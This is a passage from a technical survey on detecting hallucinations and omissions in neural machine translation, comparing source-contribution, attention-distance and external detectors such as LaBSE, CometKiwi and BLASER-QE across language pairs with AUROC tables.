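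Source contribution can also help repair translations. In Dale and colleagues' repair experiment, annotators judged 49% of the final translations correct when they were selected from the candidates by source contribution, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. Only the difference between source contribution and LaBSE was statistically significant. Source contribution reduced hallucinations about as much as COMET-QE did, which makes it useful for languages without a good quality estimator.

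### Why partial hallucinations split into two groups

The distribution of scores probably explains the gap between the two halves of the table. Source contribution showed the same pattern as sequence log-probability. Lesser errors scored much like correct translations, and strongly detached hallucinations formed two groups, one near the lesser errors and one near the fully detached hallucinations. A threshold on either score can catch the group near the fully detached hallucinations, but it can't catch the other group without also flagging many correct translations.

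Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may hide partial hallucinations. Suppose that in a translation of twenty tokens, each token that follows the source has a source share of 0.7 and each invented token has 0.4, and the translation's score is the average. A fully detached hallucination, with twenty invented tokens, scores 0.40. A translation with sixteen invented tokens scores 0.46, and one with four scores 0.64. If correct translations range from 0.62 to 0.78, the translation with four invented tokens looks normal. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) describes a similar problem in answers that language models write from retrieved documents, where averaging dilutes the contributions to important words because most of the other words only link them.

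Averaging would produce two separate groups of scores if most strongly detached hallucinations had either few invented tokens or a great many. If the proportion of invented tokens varied evenly, the scores would spread out evenly too. Dale and colleagues left open whether this proportion or the type of detachment matters more. The labels may also contribute to the split, because the two translators often disagreed about which translations were strongly detached.

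Even a score for each token might miss small errors. If a model translates *Dienstag* (Tuesday) as "Thursday", it has probably used the source word but mistranslated it. The wrong word can have a normal source share because ALTI+ measures how much information came from the source, not whether the model used it correctly.

The external detectors do not fill this gap. Of these, only LaBSE clearly ranked fully detached hallucinations below strongly detached ones and both below the rest, but it missed most lesser errors. Nearly all the entailment scores were close to 0 or 1, so they separated fully detached hallucinations well from correct translations but indicated little about an error's severity.

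### A detector trained on contribution patterns

The source's total share doesn't show which source tokens the model used or when. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, looked for signs of hallucination in these details. They provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling or capitalising words in the source, or by inserting a random token at the start. This gave them 2,200 pairs, each with a reasonable translation of the original sentence and a completely different translation of the altered one. They then measured the contributions with relevance propagation.

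The source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The hallucinations stood out because the model kept relying on the same few source tokens, often near the start of the sentence. In a good translation, the source tokens that matter change as the model moves through the sentence. To measure this change, the researchers divided the translation into short segments, averaged the source contributions in each, and calculated how similar neighbouring segments were. They called this similarity staticity.

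This seems to contradict Dale and colleagues' finding that a low total share identifies fully detached hallucinations. The two studies differ in attribution method, languages and kinds of hallucination, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Many of the German–English hallucinations contain familiar stock text, which a model can continue with little information from the source. When an altered source disrupts translation, the model may instead keep relying on the same few source words.

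Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a neural network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the staticity scores and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. They made about 1,000 training examples by altering source sentences, so they needed no human labels.

For testing, they collected natural translations of unfamiliar text: 408 English–Chinese translations of TED talks, of which 111 were hallucinations, and 423 German–English translations of European Union law, of which 189 were. Three annotators labelled each set. Most of the translations had low scores from automatic metrics, and about 50 in each set were random. The AUROC figures are:

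| Detector | English–Chinese | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution patterns | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| Same patterns from attention weights | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| Translation model's probability | 0.498 | 0.377 |
| COMET-QE | 0.894 | 0.824 |
| LASER | 0.753 | 0.895 |
| Language model trained on synthetic errors | 0.933 | 0.456 |

The probability score did no better than guessing on one set and worse than guessing on the other. Xu and colleagues found that it could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones. Unfamiliar text probably makes this problem worse, because a model is less confident on such text even when its translation is right. Likelihood's good results on familiar German–English text therefore do not guarantee similar results on other text.

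Staticity accounts for much of the new detector's success. Removing it lowered the AUROC to 0.800 for English–Chinese and 0.766 for German–English, while removing the contributions of the first and last source tokens barely changed the AUROC. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) found supporting evidence in the labelled German–English data, where attention moved less from one step to the next in hallucinations. A score for how consistently the model returned to the same source position had an AUROC of 0.957 for fully detached hallucinations, 0.672 for strongly detached ones and 0.508 for repetitions. So staticity, too, is a strong sign mainly of full detachment, at least when measured from attention.

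Xu and colleagues also tested their detector on Chinese translations of 10,000 random news sentences, because their test sets contain far more hallucinations than ordinary output does. Of the 20 translations that the detector rated most suspicious, nine (45%) were hallucinations. They then set the detector and LASER to flag 1% of the translations each. Nine translations were flagged by both, and eight of those (89%) were hallucinations. Nobody checked the unflagged translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown. The detector wrongly flagged some garbled or incomplete translations, and it could miss hallucinations that arose when the model mistranslated a long run of rare words.

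### Newer translation models

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) appears to be the latest direct test of source contribution in language models that translate. It applied ALTI to Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation. Each prompt contained five example translations before the sentence to translate, so the model could draw on the examples as well as the source.

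For Tower, a low source share detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.973 from German into English and 0.887 from English into Russian. For Llama 2 from English into Russian, the AUROC was 0.523, barely better than guessing. These figures rest on only 11, 10 and 23 hallucinations respectively, labelled by another language model. The score worked mainly when the model copied one of the example translations, which Tower usually did when it hallucinated but Llama 2 did not. The method also needed so much memory that Zaranis and colleagues left out examples longer than 400 tokens.

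Researchers have applied related measures to other tasks. *TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each token in an answer among sources such as the question, the retrieved documents and the text already written. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) measured how two speech models divided their attention between the audio and the words already written, and trained a simple classifier on the result. When one of the models, Voxtral-3B, transcribed parliamentary speeches, the classifier scored 0.67 on a summary of precision and recall (1 is perfect), compared with 0.44 for the best measure of the model's uncertainty. When the other model, Qwen-2-Audio, transcribed noisy telephone calls, the classifier scored 0.60, compared with 0.69 for perplexity. The paper also tested speech translation and found that the classifier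 needed separate training for each task.

Another obstacle is that the model's internals may not be available. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, worked on commercial translation and had to check the output without attention weights. They also found that LaBSE could not reliably detect short, plausible additions by language models, such as a Dutch translation that inserted "North Korea's" before a mention of a missile programme. They instead used a word-alignment tool and flagged any translation with two or more consecutive words that matched nothing in the source. On 197 English–Italian translations, this method found 17 of the 22 that contained additions but also raised 59 false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from imperfect alignments or legitimate differences in wording, and three were helpful clarifications of the kind a human translator might add.

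## Comparing attention patterns with those of good translations

Sequence log-probability and source contribution both detect fully detached hallucinations well and repetitions badly. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues found that a model's attention can reveal both kinds of error, though not with a single measurement. They looked for any unusual attention pattern, whereas earlier attention detectors checked for one known symptom, such as heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token.

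### How attention spreads over the source

Cross-attention lets the decoder of an encoder–decoder model use information from the source text. For each token of the translation, the decoder gives every source token a weight, and these weights sum to one. Every decoder layer has several parallel "heads", each of which computes its own set of weights. The researchers averaged the weights from the eight heads in the last of the German–English model's six decoder layers.

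They then averaged over the tokens of the translation to get the source mass distribution:

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} a_{k,j}$$

Here *a_{k,j}* is the decoder's attention to source token *j* when generating token *k*, and *L* is the number of tokens in the translation. *π_j* is the share of the total attention on source token *j*.

Suppose a source and its translation have four words each. A good translation that attends fully to each source word in turn has a source mass distribution (the attention to each source word, averaged over all steps) of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25. A hallucination that attends only to the first word has 1, 0, 0, 0. Attention is equally concentrated in both at any single step, so only the average distinguishes them. But the average discards the order in which the model attended to the source words, so a translation produced by attending to them in reverse would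 look normal.

### Distance from uniform attention

The simplest of the three detectors, called Wass-to-Unif in the paper, needs no reference data. It measures how far the source mass distribution is from a uniform one, in which each of the *n* source tokens receives the same share:

$$s_{\text{unif}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

If four source words receive 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the attention, their shares differ from an even 0.25 by 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. These differences add up to 0.90, and half of that is 0.45, so 45% of the attention would have to move to make the distribution even. The maximum for four words is 0.75, when one word receives all the attention.

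This is a special case of the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory. If two distributions are two piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the effort of moving each unit. In this detector every move takes the same effort, however far the attention travels, so the score doesn't depend on which words receive the attention.

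A high score suggests a hallucination because models often put most of their attention on a few uninformative tokens, such as punctuation, when they hallucinate. The ignored-source score detects much the same pattern, and the two detectors perform almost identically on fully detached hallucinations.

### Distance to good translations

Good translations do not have perfectly even attention, so a uniform distribution is a crude standard. The second detector, Wass-to-Data, instead uses the 250,000 attention patterns stored from the model's own good translations. Each is the source mass distribution of a held-out translation with a high COMET score. The researchers scored a new translation in four steps:

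1. Compute its source mass distribution.
2. Select the stored translations whose length is within 10% of the new one. A translation of 20 tokens is compared only with those of 18 to 22 tokens. If more than 1,000 remain, take a random 1,000.
3. Compute the Wasserstein-1 distance to each of them.
4. Average the four smallest distances.

In the Wasserstein-1 distance, the cost of moving attention grows with the number of positions it moves. For a stored distribution *r*, the distance is the total difference between the two running sums:

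$$W_1(\pi, r) = \sum_{i}\left|\sum_{j \le i}\pi_j - \sum_{j \le i} r_j\right| \qquad\qquad s_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in N} W_1(\pi, r)$$

where *N* is the set of the four nearest stored distributions. Take the example of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 again. Its distance to a stored pattern of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 is 0.6, because 0.6 of the attention moves one position. Its distance to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 is 1.8, because the same amount moves three positions. A flat cost would give 0.6 in both cases. Using one in this detector lowered the AUROC over all hallucinations from 0.842 to 0.818, so the location of the attention does carry information.

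The quality of the stored translations matters little. When the researchers stored translations of any quality, the AUROC fell only to 0.833, so hallucinations apparently have attention patterns unlike those of most of the model's output, including most of its ordinary mistakes. Comparing each translation with 5,000 stored examples instead of 1,000 raised the AUROC by only 0.002. Speed is not a serious obstacle. Scoring all 3,415 labelled translations took a little over four minutes on ordinary processors, compared with less than half a second for distance from uniform attention.

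### Combining the two distances

The third detector, Wass-Combo, first checks the distance from uniform attention. If that is extremely high, it becomes the score. Otherwise the detector uses the distance to good translations:

$$s_{\text{combo}} = \begin{cases}\tilde{s}_{\text{unif}} & \text{if } s_{\text{unif}} > \tau\\ s_{\text{data}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold *τ* is the 99.9th percentile among the stored good translations, so only one in a thousand of them exceeds it. The tilde marks a score that is rescaled because the two distances have different ranges.

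Applying the two checks in sequence raised the AUROC from 0.842, for the distance to good translations alone, to 0.872, while a weighted average of the two distances never beat that single distance. The two-stage version reached 0.858 with a threshold at the 99th percentile and 0.847 with one at the 99.99th, where fewer fully detached hallucinations exceed it. The researchers compared these thresholds on the same labelled set that they used for the main results, so the advantage of the combination may be slightly overstated.

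### Results by kind of hallucination

The first table gives AUROC on the labelled German–English translations. All figures come from Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, who also tested source contribution and got results close to those of Dale and colleagues.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.711 | 0.802 |
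| Source contribution | 0.843 | 0.982 | 0.714 | 0.738 |
| Distance from uniform attention | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.698 | 0.722 |
| Distance to good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.776 |
| Combination of the two distances | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| CometKiwi (external) | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.930 | 0.818 |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.846 | 0.897 |

The second table gives the false positive rate at 90% recall, where lower is better.

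| Detector | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 4.6% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| Source contribution | 2.2% | 76.7% | 89.4% |
| Distance from uniform attention | 3.3% | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Distance to good translations | 36.6% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| Combination of the two distances | 3.6% | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| CometKiwi (external) | 33.7% | 23.8% | 43.0% |
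| LaBSE (external) | 0.5% | 50.3% | 28.9% |

The combination is the best internal detector overall, but nearly all of its advantage over sequence log-probability comes from repetitions. It is about 0.01 better on fully detached hallucinations and about 0.01 worse on strongly detached ones. Even for repetitions, catching 90% of them means flagging 41% of the other translations in this deliberately difficult set.

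CometKiwi and LaBSE have opposite strengths. CometKiwi, a quality estimator, is the best detector of repetitions, which human raters also mark down heavily. It is much weaker on fully detached hallucinations, which are fluent sentences unrelated to the source. *xCOMET* reports that the far larger CometKiwi-XXL scored 0.834 on fully detached hallucinations and 0.902 on repetitions, both lower than the original CometKiwi's scores. LaBSE almost never misses a fully detached hallucination, but it is weaker on repetitions because a translation that repeats correct content can still have a vector close to that of its source.

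The paper's claim that the attention detector has far fewer false alarms than CometKiwi is doubtful. It rests on an overall false positive rate of 53.6% for CometKiwi, against 47.6% for the combination. But the second table shows that a threshold with a false positive rate of about 43% catches 90% of the strongly detached hallucinations. These are the hardest kind for CometKiwi, so the same threshold catches at least 90% of each other kind, and the overall rate can't be higher than about 43%. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) gives the same AUROC for CometKiwi but a false positive rate of 35.2%, which fits the figures by type. If that rate is correct, CometKiwi raises fewer false alarms than the attention detector at 90% recall.

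Himmi and colleagues also tested whether the detectors complement one another. They used 100,000 unlabelled translations to put the scores on a common scale, then combined them. CometKiwi and LaBSE together reached an AUROC of 0.933. Adding the attention combination raised this to 0.941 and cut the false positive rate from 20.7% to 17.3%, so attention contains some information that the two external models lack. The best mixture of four detectors also included source contribution and reached 0.945, but the researchers picked it using the labels, so a different mixture might do best on new data.

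### Why the two distances catch different errors

The length filter explains much of the success with repetitions. A repetitive translation is often far too long for its source. Suppose the model writes thirty tokens for a source of ten. The filter selects good translations of 27 to 33 tokens, most of which also have sources of about thirty tokens. Attention spread evenly over ten positions is, on average, ten positions away from attention spread evenly over thirty, so the repetitive translation gets a very high score even if its attention covers the whole source. Replacing the filter with a random sample of stored translations lowered the AUROC over all hallucinations from 0.842 to 0.807.

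Distance from uniform attention cannot detect this mismatch because it is computed for one source at a time. A model that repeatedly attends to the same source words may spread its attention fairly evenly among them.

For full detachment, by contrast, distance from uniform attention works better. A stock sentence about friendly staff may have a normal length for its source, so the length filter doesn't catch it. But its attention is extremely concentrated on a few tokens, which distance from uniform attention measures directly. The distance to good translations probably weakens this signal in two ways. Moving a peak of attention to a neighbouring position adds little to the distance, and a concentrated pattern only has to resemble the four most similar of up to 1,000 good translations, some of which will be fairly concentrated themselves.

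Onyshchuk and colleagues found the same division in 2026 when they analysed all six decoder layers on the same data. Distance from uniform attention had an AUROC of 0.937 for full detachment and 0.568 for repetitions, while distance to good translations had 0.801 and 0.790. Unlike the original, their version of the first measure was computed separately for each output token and gave a larger distance when attention had to be moved further to make it uniform. In the last layer, its AUROC dropped to 0.750 for full detachment and 0.374 for repetitions. The original detector also used that layer but did well on full detachment, perhaps because it averaged attention over the output tokens first. In the last layer, attention in a good translation also concentrates on a few source words at each step, but on different ones each time, so the average is more even.

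They also saw a difference at the start of the output. In correct translations, attention moved quickly around the source for roughly the first quarter of the sentence and then settled, while in hallucinations it was concentrated from the first token. A system might therefore be able to stop a hallucination before finishing it, but they did not test this.

### The hallucinations that escape

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues examined what the combination missed when they set its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on 100,000 clean translations. Most of the repetitions it missed were mild. One translation describes a product as unmistakable "in design and design", where the German has two different nouns. Another has villagers meeting "for fun and fun" instead of for a chat and a party. More than 90% of the missed repetitions also failed to trigger the repeated-phrase rule.

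This is unsurprising given how the method works. A single repeated word hardly changes the length of the translation, so the filter still selects suitable examples, but averaging over the whole sentence hides the word's effect on attention. Many of these cases are close to small errors, and the average log-probability has the same difficulty with a single wrong word.

The detector also missed some strongly detached hallucinations in which only a small part of the output had no basis in the source, and fully detached outputs that copied the German. When a model copies, its attention moves through the source word by word, as in a good translation. Comparing the text of the output with the source easily catches such copies.

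### Romanian and Nepali

The researchers also tested the attention detectors on the Romanian–English data, where almost all the hallucinations are fully detached, and the Nepali–English data, where almost all are repetitions. Each dataset has 7,000 translations from other models. The reference sets were smaller than for German, with about 100,000 stored distributions for Romanian and 80,000 for Nepali.

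| Detector (AUROC) | Romanian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.920 | 0.264 |
| Ignored-source score | 0.992 | 0.287 |
| Distance from uniform attention | 0.993 | 0.815 |
| Distance to good translations | 0.965 | 0.902 |
| Combination of the two distances | 0.988 | 0.902 |
| LaBSE | 0.997 | 0.923 |

CometKiwi, which was trained on these translations, scored 0.976 on the Nepali ones. As in the German–English results, distance from uniform attention works better where hallucinations are detached, and distance to good translations works better where they repeat. On Nepali, the combination is no better than distance to good translations, presumably because hardly any output had attention concentrated enough to pass the first check. The exact Nepali figures are uncertain because they are based on only 30 hallucinations. At 90% recall, the combination wrongly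 flagged 49% of the Nepali translations, compared with 20% for LaBSE.

Two pairs are also too few to show that the method works in general. Dale and colleagues rebuilt the detectors from the paper's description and came within about 0.02 of the published German–English results. But with a multilingual model, the same method performed close to chance on average across eighteen translation directions.

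### What the method requires

The method needs access to the model's cross-attention, and measuring distance to good translations also requires a reference set of translations made with the same model. Building the set takes only text in the source language. Without human translations to score against, a quality estimator or a sentence-embedding model can select the good outputs. The quality of the selected translations had little effect on the German–English results, which suggests that rough selection is enough.

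Like source contribution, attention doesn't show whether the model used the source correctly. A summary, for example, can draw on the right sentence and still distort it. Onyshchuk and colleagues ran into this problem when they used attention to detect unfaithful summaries of news articles. Their detector reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a model trained to check facts.

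Most general-purpose language models are decoder-only and have no cross-attention. The source is part of the prompt, and self-attention covers everything before the current token, including the instructions, the source and the translation so far. These models therefore have no separate attention distribution over the source to compare with stored ones. One could extract the attention to the source tokens and rescale it to sum to 1, but results from encoder–decoder models would not show whether that works.

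Other detectors for these models also use attention. *Lookback Lens* (2024) computes, for each head, how much attention goes to the supplied context relative to the newly written tokens, and trains a classifier on these ratios. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measured how far each head's attention is from uniform, an approach closer to the translation method. Van Dijk expected evenly spread attention to indicate uncertainty, whereas in the translation detector concentrated attention is the warning sign. Training a classifier on labelled answers sets the size and sign of each head's weight. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.55 for perplexity. Van Dijk tested question answering and mathematics but not translation.

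Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) did include translation in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, and their method needs no labels. They found that a few heads normally attend strongly to the preceding token, and that this attention drops when the model writes something false. Averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid the drop, so the averaging that Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues used might not suit language models. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead select the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token. A token's confidence is a weighted sum of its own probability and the previous token's confidence, with the latter multiplied by that head's attention. The average logarithm of these values gives a score much like sequence log-probability, except that doubt about one token carries over to the next.

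*OTTAWA* (2024) also uses optimal transport, but without the translation model's attention. It aligns source words with the words of the finished translation, and uses the alignment to look for hallucinations and omissions.

Some translation models still use cross-attention. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, adapted a language model into both a decoder-only and an encoder–decoder translation model. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compared Tower+, a decoder-only model with 9 billion parameters, with the older encoder–decoder model NLLB-200. Tower+ did better on most of the target languages it was trained on, but NLLB-200 did better on all the others. Those others include languages with little available text, for which it is also hardest to build a large set of good translations.

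## Hallucinations and omissions in eighteen translation directions

Most of the evidence so far comes from one small German–English model. Dale and colleagues built *HalOmi*, a dataset covering 18 translation directions, to test whether the same detectors work for other languages. Professional translators marked its hallucinations and omissions at both the sentence and word level. Several of the German–English findings did not hold on this dataset.

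### The translations and their labels

All the translations come from the smallest version (600 million parameters) of NLLB-200, an encoder–decoder model for 200 languages. Five language pairs are high-resource, meaning that plenty of parallel text exists for training: English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish. Three are low-resource: English with Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The last pair, Spanish–Yoruba, is zero-shot, meaning that the model was trained on each language paired with English but never on the two paired with each other.

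A strong model seldom hallucinates on clean text, so the researchers supplemented in-domain sentences from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test collection, with much noisier out-of-domain comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Five directions, all low-resource or zero-shot, have only FLORES sentences, so the comparison between high- and low-resource languages is partly confounded by the kind of text.

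The researchers chose some translations at random and others because existing detectors scored them badly. These detectors included sequence log-probability, source contribution and LaBSE, so the test set includes translations that they wrongly flagged. After the researchers discarded garbled output, 144 to 197 translations remained per direction.

One translator labelled each translation and a second reviewed the labels. They counted a wrong word as a hallucination, rather than a mistranslation, only if they found no plausible connection between it and any source word. In one English source sentence, a hockey player had two goals and two assists in a win over Atlanta. In the Chinese translation, he received two awards in Atlanta's game, but he did not receive any awards. The translators marked only the final clause as a hallucination.

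Severity depends on the number of words affected. One or two hallucinated words make a word-level hallucination, and three or more make a partial one. In a full hallucination, at most one or two words have any basis in the source. The same scale applies to omitted source words.

### A score for ranking by severity

Because there are four labels, including "none", the researchers extended AUROC:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrongly ordered pairs}}{\text{all pairs with different labels}}$$

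Suppose a detector ranks four translations, from most to least suspicious, as full hallucination, correct, partial hallucination, correct. Five pairs have different labels. The detector misorders one of them by placing a correct translation above the partial hallucination, so it scores 4/5, or 0.8. With only two labels, this score is the ordinary AUROC.

The score measures different things depending on the mix of labels. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas et al., 2024) reports 5 hallucinations among 146 English–Russian translations and 109 among 152 Manipuri–English translations. In English–Russian, 99% of the pairs of translations compare a hallucination with a translation that has none. In Manipuri–English, 41% compare two hallucinations of different severity, which is probably harder. This may explain some of the difference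 between high- and low-resource languages.

### Detecting hallucinations

The table gives average scores for ranking hallucinations. *OTTAWA* lists them for each direction.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Source contribution | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Attention distance | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
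| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Dale and colleagues conclude that sequence log-probability is the most consistent detector across directions, although source contribution had beaten it on German–English. Sequence log-probability averages 0.79 over all 18 directions, and source contribution averages 0.75. But most of that lead comes from English–Russian, where they score 0.95 and 0.36 based on only five hallucinations. The lead shrinks to about 0.01 without that direction, and source contribution is slightly ahead for low-resource and zero-shot pairs. The results support using sequence log-probability as a default because it is simple and never fails badly, but they don't show that it is clearly more accurate.

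External detectors depend on what their training covered. The two-way entailment detector, one of the best on German–English, dropped almost to chance on low-resource languages, scoring 0.52 for hallucinations and omissions together, compared with 0.79 in high-resource directions. Its entailment training data covers 15 languages, which do not include Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba. LaBSE also lost much of its accuracy, but less than the entailment detector did.

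The exception is BLASER-QE, a quality estimator that uses sentence vectors to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. Its developers trained it on about 123,000 human-rated translations in 62 language pairs, and the underlying vectors cover 202 written languages, according to Dale and Costa-jussà (2024), in *BLASER 2.0*. Its score of 0.79 is the best of any detector on low-resource hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* reports a 96% reduction in hallucinations using a detector based on BLASER-QE, so that figure partly depends on how well BLASER-QE works in the five languages tested.

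No detector does well on Spanish–Yoruba. The best average, 0.66, is not far above guessing.

### Why attention distance failed

The researchers built a separate reference set for each direction. They translated a million sentences per language and removed the worst fifth by each of three measures, which left about 600,000 translations per direction. Even so, the combined attention detector averaged only 0.53 on hallucinations.

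One probable cause is that most of this model's attention heads put about 75% of their attention on the source's end-of-sentence token. Even good translations therefore have very uneven attention, so distance from uniform attention means little. Removing that token and rescaling the remaining attention raised this distance's score only from 0.49 to 0.55, so there must be other causes.

The decoding settings are a likely reason. The researchers did not let the model repeat any sequence of four tokens, and they limited the length of its output. This prevents most oscillatory hallucinations, the kind for which distance to good translations had worked best. It also helps sequence log-probability, which had been weakest on repetitions, so that method's good results on *HalOmi* don't carry over to systems that allow repetition.

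### Omissions

A translation can be fluent and probable but incomplete, because the model's likelihood covers only the words in the translation. For example, the Spanish translation of the sentence about the tomb discovered in 1922 leaves out the second half of the sentence and has a sequence log-probability of −0.66. A complete and correct translation of another sentence in the same set scores lower, at −0.74.

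Ordinary source contribution has the same weakness. It averages over the tokens of the translation, and each of those may draw on the source normally. Dale and colleagues therefore averaged over the source instead, measuring how much the model used each source token:

$$\text{contribution per source token} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{L} r_{k,i}$$

Here *n* is the number of source tokens, *L* is the number of tokens in the translation, and *r_{k,i}* is the share that source token *i* contributed to target token *k*. Suppose 0.6 of the contribution to every target token comes from the source. If a complete translation has 20 tokens for 20 source tokens, its contribution per source token is 0.6 × 20 / 20 = 0.60. If the model stops after 10 tokens, this falls to 0.30, while ordinary source contribution stays at 0.60. The tomb sentence shows the same pattern, with an ordinary source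 contribution of 0.56 and a contribution per source token of 0.29.

The researchers tested omission detection only on translations without hallucinations, because most full hallucinations also omit the whole source.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Source contribution | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Contribution per source token | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
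| Attention distance | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Sequence log-probability is only slightly better than guessing at detecting omissions in most directions. Attention distance, which failed on hallucinations, detects omissions fairly well, presumably because the model doesn't attend to the part of the source it skips. *HalOmi* reports an average of 0.64 for LaBSE, but *OTTAWA* reports 0.72.

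Contribution per source token equals ordinary source contribution multiplied by *L*/*n*, the ratio of the two lengths, so it partly measures whether the translation is too short. This works well on *HalOmi*, where many omissions are translations that stopped early, but less well for short omissions. For example, when the model translated "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public" without "in a way", the score was 0.61, higher than the 0.56 of the complete translation mentioned above. A threshold would also have to differ between languages, because some need more tokens than others for the same content.

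### Finding the affected words

For word-level detection, the researchers used the probability or source contribution of each token, and gave a word the worst score among its tokens. They also tried a contrastive log-probability:

$$\log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x) - \log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, \varnothing)$$

where ∅ is an empty source. After "The staff were very friendly and", the word "helpful" may be probable with or without the source. The difference is then close to zero, which suggests that the source did not prompt the word. In high-resource directions this difference detected hallucinated words better than the ordinary log-probability.

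To detect omissions, they swapped the roles of source and translation. The model reads the translation and calculates the probability of each source word, as if the source were the translation. An omitted word now has a probability, which should be low. This removes the main obstacle to finding omissions by likelihood, but it requires a second run through the model.

The AUROC figures are for the better variant of each method:

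| Detector | Hallucinated words, high-resource | Hallucinated words, low-resource | Omitted words, high-resource | Omitted words, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Source contribution | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Source contribution detects hallucinated words better than log-probability does, the reverse of the sentence-level result. When the model invents a stock phrase, only the first word or two may be improbable. That can be enough to lower the sentence's average, but most of the invented words still have normal probabilities. The two signals also err in different places. Log-probability tends to be low at the start of a sentence or word, where there are more ways to continue. Source contribution tends to be low at the end of a word, which the model can complete from the letters already written. A simple classifier that combined the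 two signals did noticeably better than either alone.

### Natural and induced errors

Because hallucinations are rare, many researchers have provoked them. Dale and colleagues checked whether detectors rank in the same order on provoked errors as on natural ones. They provoked errors by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which weakens the source's influence on the translation, and had translators label the resulting translations in the same way.

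| Detector and task | Natural errors | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, hallucinations | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Source contribution, hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Contribution per source token, omissions | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Two-way entailment, omissions | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The detector that is better at finding natural errors is worse than the other at finding induced ones, for both hallucinations and omissions. The reversal remained when the researchers matched the two sets for error type, text source and direction. For hallucinations, the likely reason is that the intervention reduces the source's influence, which is what source contribution measures. Other ways of inducing errors, such as misspelling the source, may distort the comparison less or differently, but a detector's success on induced errors is still weak evidence that it will catch natural ones.

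### Matching words without the translation model

*OTTAWA* looks for both errors by aligning the words of the source and the translation. An unaligned target word suggests a hallucination, and an unaligned source word suggests an omission. The method needs only the two texts and a multilingual embedding model.

Most aligners are designed for sound translations, so they find a partner for nearly every word, however poor the match. This method adds a "null" word that is the same distance from every real word, normally the median distance between source and target words. It then uses optimal transport to find the matching with the smallest total distance. A word with no close counterpart is nearer to the null word than to an unrelated word, so it tends to be matched with the null word. The hallucination and omission scores combine the proportion of unmatched words with the strength of their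 match to the null word.

With LaBSE's word vectors, it averaged 0.79 on hallucinations, level with sequence log-probability, and 0.79 on omissions, slightly above contribution per source token. On hallucinations in low-resource directions it scored 0.67, well below BLASER-QE. The null word matters mainly for hallucinations, since a standard optimal-transport aligner with the same vectors scored 0.72 on hallucinations and 0.79 on omissions.

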